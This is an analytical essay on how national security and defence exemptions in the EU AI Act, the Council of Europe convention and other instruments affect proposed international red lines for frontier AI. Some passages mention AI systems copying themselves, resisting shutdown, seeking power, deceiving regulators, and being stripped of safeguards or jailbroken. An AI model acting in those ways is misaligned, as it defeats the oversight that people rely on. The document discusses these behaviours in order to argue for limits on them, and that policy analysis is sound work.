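# National security exemptions in AI governance and their effect on international red lines

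## What AI red lines and national security exemptions are

An AI red line is a limit on what AI may do, or on what people may use it for, that holds regardless of what anyone would gain by crossing it. A national security exemption is a clause that frees activities serving defence or national security from all or part of a rule. Governments have written such exemptions into most of the AI rules they have adopted so far, including the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Scientists, campaigners and UN officials now want international red lines for the most capable AI systems, and these could end up with similar exemptions.

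An invented case shows the trouble. A commercial laboratory trains a model that can find unknown flaws in software and break in through them with no human help. A bank buys access so that it can test its own network. A defence ministry buys access to the same model so that it can get into other countries' networks. Then a treaty comes into force that forbids any AI system able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Without an exemption the ministry loses a weapon, and its government may well refuse to sign. With a crude exemption for the ministry, the model goes on running on the laboratory's servers, under the care of the laboratory's staff, and the main effect of the treaty is that the bank can't have it. (Better-drafted exemptions exist. Much of the argument is over whether any of them is good enough.)

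Civilian and military uses of AI already overlap in practice. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that "the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that July that civilian AI chips were appearing on the battlefield.

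### Limits on use and limits on behaviour

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the best-known campaign for such limits, defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Taken literally, this definition rules out all exemptions. But how an exemption would work in practice depends more on whether the red line prohibits a use or a behaviour.

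An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (its authors' views, not the OECD's), uses surveillance to illustrate the difference between limits on use and limits on behaviour. A limit on use forbids people to use AI for mass surveillance of public spaces, even if the system is capable of it. A limit on behaviour requires designers to build the system so that it won't track the neighbours or monitor the street, even if a user orders it to and has a legitimate task in mind. The system must also keep refusing when users try "jailbreaks", which are prompts crafted to get round a model's safeguards.

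Exempting a ministry from a limit on use is simple, at least on paper, because the ministry can be allowed to do things other customers may not without anyone altering the model. Exempting it from a limit on behaviour requires someone to build a version without the safeguard or remove the safeguard from the version everyone else has. Someone can then steal the version without the safeguard. If that safeguard was the one that stops the system from copying itself or resisting shutdown, the system can also do harm outside the ministry without anyone in the ministry intending it.

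### What the two main lists contain

The older list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among Chinese, American and other scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated 11 March, presents five red lines as a start, with more to follow. The Global Call's organisers describe the statement as a consensus of leading international experts.

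The Global Call came out on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Two civil-society groups run it, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. More than 200 people signed at the launch. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that they included ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state, and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. More than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed, though their signatures do not bind any government. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons.

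The text of the Global Call contains no red lines, though people often speak as if it did. Its organisers give ten examples on the campaign's website but say they endorse no particular one, since scientists and diplomats will have to settle the definitions.

| Subject | Global Call (examples only) | IDAIS statement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No handing of launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | |
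| Autonomous weapons | No killing without meaningful human control and clear accountability | |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance or social scoring | |
| Impersonation | No AI that passes itself off as human | |
| Children | No sexual abuse material, no hidden or manipulative dealings with minors | |
| Persuasion | No manipulation of large populations by AI that out-persuades human experts | |
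| Cyberattack | No uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | No system able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No deployment of systems that help develop them | No system that substantially increases anyone's ability to design them |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | None without explicit human authorisation | None without explicit human approval and assistance |
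| Shutdown | No system that people cannot stop at once if they lose control of it | |
| Power-seeking | | No actions that unduly increase the system's own power and influence |
| Deception | | No system able to mislead designers or regulators consistently about the other four lines |

The organisers class the first six rows as uses and their other four examples as behaviours. The sorting is rough, because "uncontrolled release" is an action by the developer, not the model.

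Much of this table concerns military activity. The rows on nuclear command and autonomous weapons apply almost only to armed forces, so exempting armed forces would remove nearly all of their effect. A nuclear-armed state that used a capable model to design warheads would cross the IDAIS line on weapons of mass destruction. The organisers of the Global Call report that the same six dangers came up in every workshop they held after the launch: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and harm to children. Armed forces and their suppliers have a professional interest in at least three of these.

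A red line's reach also depends on its wording. The IDAIS line on cyberattacks covers what a system is able to do, so a ministry would breach it by keeping an attack model in reserve, even if it never used the model. The self-replication line makes an exception for explicit human approval but doesn't specify whose, so an officer's signature would seem to satisfy it. A defence laboratory could therefore run a self-improving system, with sign-off at each step, without needing a national security exemption.

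Some red lines are also much easier to define than others. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* points out that self-replication involves identifiable actions, whereas power-seeking is hard to distinguish from gathering the computing power a user's task needs. The essay proposes defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. Until that is done, a state that crosses a vague line can deny having crossed it.

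### The end-2026 deadline

The Global Call's signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with the lines already in operation and backed by robust enforcement. By early December 2026 governments had not done so, and they don't appear to have come close.

The organisers had also suggested softer outcomes for the same date: a General Assembly resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers to launch talks on a treaty. Governments produced something weaker than either. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, a group of leaders and ministers asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability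 thresholds. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.) The leaders named no red lines and did not mention armed forces. A day later, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission among the signatories, but not the United States or China.

On 24 September CeSIA, The Future Society and others recalled the deadline in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) and urged governments to open negotiations on international thresholds "now", which suggests that none were under way. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) in Paris. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, but set no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris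 Call*. Again neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, or by late 2027, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### How to draft an exemption

No treaty text exists, so the wording of an exemption clause is undecided. Drafters have to decide what criterion defines the exemption, whether it carries conditions, and who judges whether it applies. These three choices can be combined in any way. The clauses below are all invented examples.

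An exemption by purpose depends on what the AI is used for, as in "This treaty does not apply to the use of AI for national defence." In the case of the cyber model, the treaty does not cover the ministry's break-ins, but it does cover the bank's testing and the software that runs the ministry's canteen. This type of exemption is weak because a model's purpose can change faster than the model does. The laboratory trained its model for every customer at once, so it could plausibly tell one inspector that the training was commercial and another that it was for defence.

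An exemption by actor depends on who builds or uses the AI. For example, a treaty might state that it "does not bind armed forces or intelligence services." A defence ministry would then be exempt in everything it does, including work unrelated to security. A private laboratory would still be bound, so it could not lawfully train a prohibited model for the ministry to use. The ministry would have to build the model itself, or the drafters would have to extend the exemption to suppliers, which would give any company with a defence contract a reason to claim it.

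An exemption by system excludes particular products from the treaty, for example: "This treaty does not apply to AI systems on a state's register of military equipment." This works for a missile's guidance software, which has no civilian buyers. It works badly for the cyber model, because registering the model would exempt the bank's copy as well as the ministry's, and leaving it off the register would exempt neither. The laboratory could avoid this problem by making a military version that is truly separate from the civilian one.

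A blanket exemption has no conditions, for example "Nothing in this treaty applies to national defence." A conditional exemption applies only if a state meets tests set out in the treaty, for example "A state may depart from Article 4 for national defence where no less dangerous means would serve." Under the conditional clause, the ministry would have to explain why it needs a model that attacks on its own when a human operator with a weaker tool might be enough.

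Somebody must then decide whether that explanation is good enough. The treaty can leave the decision to the state: "Each state shall determine for itself whether this exemption applies." Or it can let other parties challenge the claim: "Any party may ask the review panel to decide whether a claimed exemption is valid." Conditions that a state applies to itself in secret restrict it little more than a blanket exemption would. Outside review can help even under a blanket clause, because a panel could still rule that spying on a domestic protest movement, for example, was never national defence.

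### Who counts as a military developer

How well any of these clauses fits depends on who makes the AI. Exemptions by actor are designed for defence bodies that build models with their own staff and computers, and they fit that case well. A ministry may instead order a system from a contractor. Because the contractor is a private company, a clause about armed forces doesn't cover it unless the drafters add it by name. An exemption by purpose covers the contractor's system fairly easily, since the system has one customer and one purpose.

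Some commercial laboratories supply armed forces with a model they also sell to other customers, and may have trained it before any ministry ordered it. No clause fits this case well, as the cyber model shows. The term "military developer" covers all of these, including the commercial laboratory, but only for work that reaches armed forces.

Such laboratories have had to set their own limits. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite a dispute from early 2026 between the US Department of War and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their contract, worth $200 million, barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that act with full autonomy, and Anthropic would not drop either limit. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own firms to keep to the same limits. Both restrictions match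 examples on the Global Call's list. But they were terms in one company's contract, and a ministry that objects to such terms can look for another supplier.

### Three positions

Some people think red lines should bind civilian developers but not armed forces, because the major military powers won't sign otherwise. Others would apply the same lines to everyone, because they think a system that escapes control is equally dangerous whoever owns it. A third group also wants limits on armed forces, but in separate agreements that suit military secrecy and rivalry. An example might be the November 2026 understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, although neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

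The disagreement is mostly about facts. It is unclear whether an exemption would persuade the military powers to join an agreement, or whether separate talks would go any better. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a conference that ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate on autonomous weapons. The camps also disagree about whether military AI development can be kept separate from civilian development, how much of the danger an exemption would leave uncovered, and whether outsiders could check a military developer without learning its secrets. These questions overlap. Somebody who doubts that inspectors will ever get into a military data centre may still want armed forces covered, if only because a commercial laboratory with both military and civilian customers could otherwise shut inspectors out of the whole building.

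## What existing AI rules exclude

Most AI rules that exempt defence do so according to what a system is used for, and the EU's AI Act has an unusually detailed clause of this kind. The Act, in force since August 2024, bans a short list of practices and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that police forces and employers use to judge people. It places separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. The bans, in Article 5, are the nearest thing to red lines in EU law, but none of them binds a state acting purely for national security. They include bans on social scoring, scraping photographs from the internet to build face-recognition databases, and most live face recognition by police in public places.

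### The wording of the EU AI Act

The exclusion is in Article 2(3), which has three parts. In Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, a law firm's copy of the article and its recitals, they come to this:

- The Act does not apply to areas outside EU law, and does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work.
- It does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets them, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", with or without modification.
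- It does not apply to systems that stay outside the EU market, if people in the EU use their output exclusively for those same purposes.

The exemption covers output because the EU AI Act normally applies to a foreign company whenever someone in the EU uses what its system produces. Without that provision, the Act would apply to an American firm that analyses satellite pictures at home and sends an EU defence ministry a list of suspected missile sites.

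The phrase "where and in so far" ties the exemption to what someone is doing with a system at the time, so no system is permanently exempt. The Commission's original proposal exempted systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law. Read literally, that would have let a system built for an army stay exempt whatever it was later used for. The final text dropped development as a ground for exemption but kept the member states' addition of national security, which covers intelligence services as well as armed forces.

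The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that whether a system is exempt depends on its purpose or use, not on who operates it. A private company that runs surveillance for an intelligence agency is therefore exempt. *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide by the compliance vendor Modulos, points out that the exemption does not cover a defence ministry that uses AI to sift job applications.

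The Act's limits on live face recognition depend on the purpose. Police may use it in public places only to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in serious cases. They need a national law that permits it, an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, an entry in a register, and prior permission from a judge or an independent authority. None of these requirements would apply to an intelligence agency that ran the same software on the same cameras to gather intelligence, because the Act exempts national security uses entirely.

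The scope of the AI Act's exemption therefore depends on what national security means. The European Commission takes its definition from the EU's Court of Justice, which describes national security as protecting "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society", including by preventing terrorism. Road safety and the running of the courts don't qualify. But the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou shows in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that EU law defines public security, a police matter that falls under the Act, in very similar terms. The Court distinguishes the two by how grave a threat is and whether it is present or foreseeable, as opposed to general and permanent. That test may work for a judge reviewing a past operation, but it is of little use to a company deciding how to label a product before anyone has bought it.

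Article 2(3) does not require a state to announce that it is relying on the exemption or to give reasons. A regulator or court could still reject a claim to the exemption, but only if someone brings it to their attention.

### When a military system goes civilian

Recital 24 explains how the Act treats systems with both exempt and non-exempt uses. (Recitals help courts interpret a law's articles but don't create duties of their own.) If an organisation uses an exempt system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies and the organisation must make the system comply. If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, it must comply from the start. The Act doesn't stop armed forces from using the system in either case. A civilian product that an army adopts is exempt when the army uses it.

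If a border police force borrows an army's drone software for detecting people moving at night, even for a weekend, the Act covers that use from the start, and the European Commission says someone must check compliance before it begins. The police may also take on the manufacturer's duties, because anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose counts as its provider under the Act. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) expect that a repurposed military system would usually be high-risk and need the EU's CE mark, but they doubt that anything guarantees this will happen.

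An organization that borrows a military AI system for civilian use may be unable to comply with the EU's AI Act even if it wants to. The Act requires records of how a high-risk system's developer gathered and checked the training data, and an army's training data may be classified. Besliu (2026) reports in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that a purely military system also won't have gone through the Act's conformity assessment. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that military AI is still governed, since procurement and certification standards are in effect mandatory. But meeting those standards is not the same as passing the Act's assessment, and a digital-rights campaigner in the same article objects that a check when the system moves into civilian use comes too late to show what went into it.

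Enforcing the AI Act also depends on someone noticing when a military system moves into civilian use. According to Besliu, no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to AI systems funded by the European Defence Fund after a project ends. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a package of amendments that negotiators agreed in May 2026, delays the high-risk duties until December 2027 for uses such as policing and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A police force that borrows military drone software before December 2027 must respect the outright bans but does not have to follow the rules on data, testing and human oversight. The package amends other paragraphs of Article 2 but leaves paragraph 3, which contains the military and national security exemption, unchanged.

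### Whether the exemption covers general-purpose models

The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained algorithm on its own. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) explains that it becomes part of a system once someone adds components such as a user interface or hardware. A general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can do a wide range of tasks competently and can be built into many different products. Companies that put such models on the market have duties regardless of what their customers build, and the duties are heavier for models with what the Act calls systemic risk.

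Article 2(3) exempts only "AI systems", at least in the parts about purpose and output. This looks deliberate, because other paragraphs of the article mention models explicitly. Paragraph 1 lists general-purpose models separately among the things the Act covers, and the exemptions for scientific research (paragraph 6) and testing before release (paragraph 8) refer to "AI systems or AI models". The European Commission's public guidance, *Scope and objectives*, likewise describes the military exemption as one for AI systems, and Modulos concludes that a model's provider keeps its duties even when a customer's classified system is exempt.

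There are two decent replies. First, the opening part of Article 2(3), on member states' powers over national security, isn't limited to systems, so a government could argue that EU regulators interfere with those powers if they demand the technical file of a model its army relies on. Second, Recital 24 justifies the exemption on the grounds that defence is a matter for member states and international law. This reasoning fits models as well as systems, and it would be odd to exempt a system but regulate the model that is its main component.

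The replies seem weak for a model that is also on general sale. Its provider owes the duties because it sells to civilians, and adding a military customer is no reason to drop them. The replies are much stronger for a model that only an army will use. The wording still favours regulation, and the EU's court reads security exceptions narrowly, but it is hard to imagine the Commission testing the point against a defence ministry's own laboratory.

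Few jurisdictions outside the EU regulate AI models at all. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one and leaving out the United States and China. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions on what people do with AI outnumbered prohibitions on what AI is able to do by nearly four to one. Most of the prohibitions are therefore the kind that is easiest to exempt a ministry from, and few are the kind that a red line on dangerous capabilities would need.

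### One model, three customers

The cyber model from the previous section shows how these rules fit together if we assume that it is general-purpose and that its maker sells it in the EU.

If a laboratory offers an AI model to the public, it must meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and the Act also covers the product built around the model. A defence ministry might then buy an ordinary subscription and use it to break into foreign networks. The Act doesn't cover the ministry's use, but the laboratory's duties stay the same because it put the product on the market for the public, including banks.

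Next, the laboratory makes a modified version that it sells only to the ministry, without the safeguards that make the public version refuse requests for certain attacks. This version is exempt because the laboratory markets it exclusively for defence, but the original model remains regulated. It is unclear whether the laboratory must count the unsafeguarded copy when it assesses the risks of its model, since a regulator could treat the copy as the same model with some settings changed, while the laboratory could call it a separate defence product. If the laboratory later sells the modified version to even one bank, it is no longer marketing it exclusively for defence, and the exemption ends. If the ministry lends it to the police for a fraud inquiry, the police must comply with the Act for that inquiry.

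According to Verfassungsblog's analysis, a supplier with both kinds of customer in cases like this one has to maintain at least two versions of its system, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't have to, and the second may not be worth the expense. If that is right, some military buyers will end up with the compliant version because it is already available. This seems less likely for the cyber model, because the ministry is paying to have the safeguards removed.

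Finally, an army may want its own model. If its own staff build and run it, the system is exempt, and the general-purpose duties probably never arise because nobody puts the model on the market. Paragraph 8 also exempts research and testing before the army starts using the model, as it would for a civilian laboratory. If a contractor builds the model and sells it to the army, the system is still exempt, but the contractor has supplied a general-purpose model commercially, so under the plain wording the duties apply to it. In practice, the contractor would invoke member states' powers over national security, and its government would support it.

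### What the EU's court has ruled on national security

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided two sets of cases about phone and internet records. *Privacy International* concerned British rules under which telecoms companies handed data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that made companies keep such data. Governments argued that EU privacy law didn't apply because the EU treaties leave national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The CJEU rejected this argument and held that a measure's national security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

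The Court held that EU law applies when a state orders a private company to keep or hand over data, but that national law governs interception the state carries out with its own staff and equipment. Orders to companies must be proportionate and respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, as PILA's *CJEU rules mass surveillance by member states must respect privacy* (2020) summarises. *La Quadrature du Net* in effect created a conditional exemption by allowing a state that faces a serious present or foreseeable threat to order general data retention for a limited time, subject to review by a court or an independent body.

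Lawyers disagree about what this means for the AI Act. The Verfassungsblog post argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with case law that ranks above ordinary legislation, and that the Court could narrow it. The clause applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it exempts private companies in the very situation where the Court had said EU law governs them. Constantino and van der Linden conclude more modestly from the same judgment that the treaties did not require the EU to exempt national security from the Act, so the exemption was a choice.

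The Court could more easily read "national security" and "exclusively" narrowly in Article 2(3) of the AI Act than strike the clause down. In both 2020 judgments, it was enforcing duties that an EU directive had already placed on telecoms companies and that governments were trying to override. The AI Act creates no duties in the area Article 2(3) exempts, so to strike the clause down the Court would more or less have to hold that EU legislators were bound to regulate intelligence work. The European Commission seems to expect something like a narrow reading, since its guidelines quote both judgments when they explain the exemption. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* fairly calls the reach of EU law in this area "unclear and convoluted".

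EU data protection law still applies to much of what the AI Act leaves out. If an intelligence agency's AI runs on personal data that internet companies or the police first collected, the 2020 judgments already keep that processing within EU law, according to Verfassungsblog's analysis. This protects people whose data the state feeds into a surveillance system, but it doesn't cover a model that hacks power stations or helps design a pathogen, because those uses may not involve personal data.

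### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) reproduces the text and the drafters' explanatory report. The convention has separate exemptions for national security and defence, which work quite differently.

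Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, "with the understanding that" it conducts them in line with international law, including human rights obligations, and with respect for its democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, where such activities interfere with human rights, the law must provide for them, and they must be necessary and proportionate as far as the relevant human rights treaties require. The report also explains that the convention still covers dual-use systems to the extent that they are intended for other purposes, and ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

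Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's AI convention reads in full: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It sets no conditions on the exclusion and does not mention human rights. The drafters took the wording from the Council's founding statute of 1949, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. In their report, they add only that international law still covers military AI.

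The convention exempts national security activities conditionally and national defence entirely. The condition may add little, because every obligation it mentions already bound the state through other treaties, and Article 3(2) doesn't say who would judge whether the state had met them. The words "necessary" and "proportionate" appear only in the explanatory report, and Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the report is an aid to interpretation without the authority of the treaty. Constantino and van der Linden record that an earlier draft exempted only the protection of "essential" national security interests. The final text omits the word "essential".

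*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, by Babická and Giacomin, two lawyers at the International Commission of Jurists, also calls Article 3(2) a blanket exemption. It contrasts the exemption with the practice of the European Court of Human Rights, which generally asks whether a restriction on rights for national security was lawful, necessary and proportionate. The comparison also counts in the convention's favour, because Article 3 does not take any cases away from that court. A person wrongly targeted by an exempt system could still bring a claim under the older European Convention on Human Rights, which applies to armed forces and allows states to suspend some rights in wartime. They would lose the protections that the AI convention adds, which are its rules on transparency, risk management, and telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

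The boundary between national security and national defence is also unclear. A military intelligence unit that uses AI to break into a foreign ministry's email could describe the operation as either. The convention's understanding about international law applies to activities that protect national security, but the convention does not cover national defence at all. A well-advised government will therefore describe the operation as defence.

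### The UN resolution and the White House accord

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which set up a scientific panel of 40 experts who report yearly on the risks and benefits of AI, and an annual Global Dialogue in which governments and others discuss how to govern it. The opening paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) states that the resolution and the activities of both bodies "are limited to the non-military domain". This clause restricts what the panel may study and what the Dialogue may discuss. It does not exempt developers from any duties, because the resolution places none on them.

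The limit is narrower than the European ones because it names only the military, not intelligence services or police, so the panel could presumably examine AI surveillance by a security agency. The limit is harder to apply to frontier models, because a model's ability to find software flaws is the same whether a bank or a cyber command is using it, and the resolution doesn't define the military domain. The panel can probably assess this capability as a civilian danger as long as it doesn't examine military use. But a treaty on red lines that grew out of the Dialogue would start with armed forces excluded, and someone would have to argue for including them. One opportunity may come at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, when states can reconsider the terms of both bodies.

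The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 by President Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact with a vague reference to possible future laws.

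Neither Mascellino nor Basu reports any clause exempting or including military use. If the text is silent on this, the accord covers a signatory's frontier models whoever buys them, including the Pentagon. That would make it broader on this point than the AI Act, though much weaker in every other way. It would still not cover defence contractors that haven't signed or models the government builds for itself. Its wording also leaves room for military work without an exemption. According to Mascellino, companies should ensure that their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways", which does not rule out a model breaking into an enemy's network on an officer's orders.

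### National laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is close to the EU model. Article 4 excludes AI that serves only national defence or national security. The government has to specify which AI qualifies in a published presidential decree, so outsiders can at least see what is exempt, whereas in the EU the user initially decides that its own purpose is exempt and may never tell anyone. But the South Korean government defines the exempt category itself and can change it by amending the decree.

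Italy's AI law of September 2025 defines its exemption by both purpose and actor. It excludes AI work for national security by the intelligence services, for cyber defence by the national cyber security agency, and for national defence by the armed forces, among others. All of them must still respect the rights in the Italian constitution. Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe convention is similar, but Italy has a constitutional court and ordinary judges who can enforce the condition if a case reaches them. Because the Italian law is national, it cannot widen the exemption in the EU's AI Act.

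National law can still limit how intelligence agencies use AI when the EU AI Act exempts them. The Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017 lets the intelligence service use data and algorithmic tools only to protect national security and the democratic legal order, and requires it to ensure that its data are accurate and complete and its models trustworthy. Constantino and van der Linden suggest that these duties may come close to the AI Act's own requirements on human oversight and accuracy, in which case Dutch citizens lose little protection through the EU exemption. They add that this depends on the country, and that other member states have questionable records on intelligence work. The Dutch example also concerns surveillance and data quality, so it has little bearing on whether an agency may build a model able to attack infrastructure by itself, which is the kind of question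 that international red lines would raise.

| Instrument | Wording on defence or security | Type of exemption | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | By purpose, blanket | None on the state's conduct; civilian use brings the system back under the Act |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(2) | A state "shall not be required to apply" it to protection of national security interests | By purpose, conditional in wording | Respect for international law and democratic institutions; no reviewer named in the clause |
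| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(4) | National defence does "not fall within the scope" | By purpose, blanket | None |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 | "limited to the non-military domain" | By purpose, blanket | None |
| White House accord | No military clause reported by Mascellino or Basu | None reported | Does not arise; the whole accord is voluntary |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 4 | AI solely for national defence or national security | By purpose, blanket | None on conduct; a presidential decree specifies what is exempt |
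| Italy, AI law of 2025 | Security and defence work by named state bodies | By purpose and actor, conditional | Respect for constitutional rights |

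## The case for exempting armed forces

Governments have rarely defended these exclusions at length. They usually give their reasons in a sentence or two of a recital, explanatory note or speech, and they were writing about product rules and human rights, not red lines for frontier models. The reasons still make a respectable argument when applied to red lines: states are responsible for their own security, the law of war is the right law for weapons, military secrecy rules out civilian audits, and, since states won't sign a treaty that binds their forces, a treaty on civilian AI alone is better than none. Someone who rejects the claims about sovereignty, law and secrecy could still favour an exemption because they expect any treaty without one to fail.

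### Sovereignty, the law of war and secrecy

EU governments have made the sovereignty argument most plainly. In late 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, circulated a compromise text of the AI Act that extended the Commission's exclusion for military purposes to national security. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* quotes the justification that national security "remains the sole responsibility of Member States" under the EU treaties. On this view, a government responsible for its country's safety must be free to choose how to protect it. The argument is even stronger internationally, because no higher authority will rescue a state that gave up a weapon its rival kept.

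The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law replied that the AI Act doesn't set security policy. Its requirements mostly ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure and meets its specification, which doesn't reduce a government's control over policy. This is a good reply about the AI Act, but a red line such as a ban on models that can attack networks by themselves does take a choice away from governments. The sovereignty argument is therefore stronger against red lines than against the AI Act, its original target.

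The Slovenian text also argued that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. The law of war has rules on telling soldiers from civilians and on how much civilian harm an attack may cause. Civilian AI law has no substitute for these rules, and some of its duties, such as telling people that an AI is assessing them, make no sense in battle. *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (Cheverton, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, likewise treats AI in military operations as a matter for the law of armed conflict, like any other capability. Even the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which opposed the national security exclusion, kept this reasoning in its proposed amendment and only added humanitarian and human rights law by name.

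This argument works well for autonomous weapons and targeting, but badly for a self-improving model that escapes from a defence laboratory, because nobody has ordered an attack and there may be no armed conflict. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, but that is a different question from whether its developers can keep control of it.

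The secrecy argument is that civilian AI rules work largely through disclosure, which could help an enemy. Developers write technical files, report test results and enter their systems in registers. For a military cyber model, the test results would list what it can and can't break into, and an enemy who read them would know what to fix. Cheverton notes that registers could easily leave out models built for defence, but that an entry for the commercial or open-source model underneath could still help an enemy who got into the register. These risks are a strong reason to avoid publication and ordinary auditors, but a weaker reason to avoid inspectors with security clearances, whom arms control treaties have used before.

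### What an exemption is supposed to achieve

The political argument is that joining a treaty is voluntary, and the states with the strongest armed forces have the most to lose from military limits. If one of these states stays out, its rivals will too, since none wants to be bound alone. Exempting armed forces means each government only has to weigh the cost to its civilian industry. People often treat the need for an exemption as obvious. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention*, for example, describes the exemptions in the Council of Europe treaty as "necessary to satisfy multiple nations" without elaborating.

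A treaty on civilian AI could still cover much of the work that red lines address, because it would set rules for the few companies that, as Cheverton observes, dominate the most advanced general-purpose AI. It would also produce definitions, tests and trained inspectors that a later military agreement could use. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, a text drafted by the United States that does not apply to the military domain. According to Cheverton, the American ambassador made a similar argument when introducing it, suggesting that it might serve as a model for dialogue on military AI, though not in the Security Council.

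This argument assumes that the civilian treaty leads to further agreements. Governments could instead treat it as sufficient, or let the forbidden work move into exempt laboratories, and the treaty might then be worse than it looks.

### How the European exclusions came about

The Act needed the agreement of the same EU governments that widened the exclusion. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and seven other civil-society groups proposed a conditional exemption instead. Their proposal kept defence operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy outside the Act but required each national security use to pass a test of strict necessity and proportionality, which the final Act does not include.

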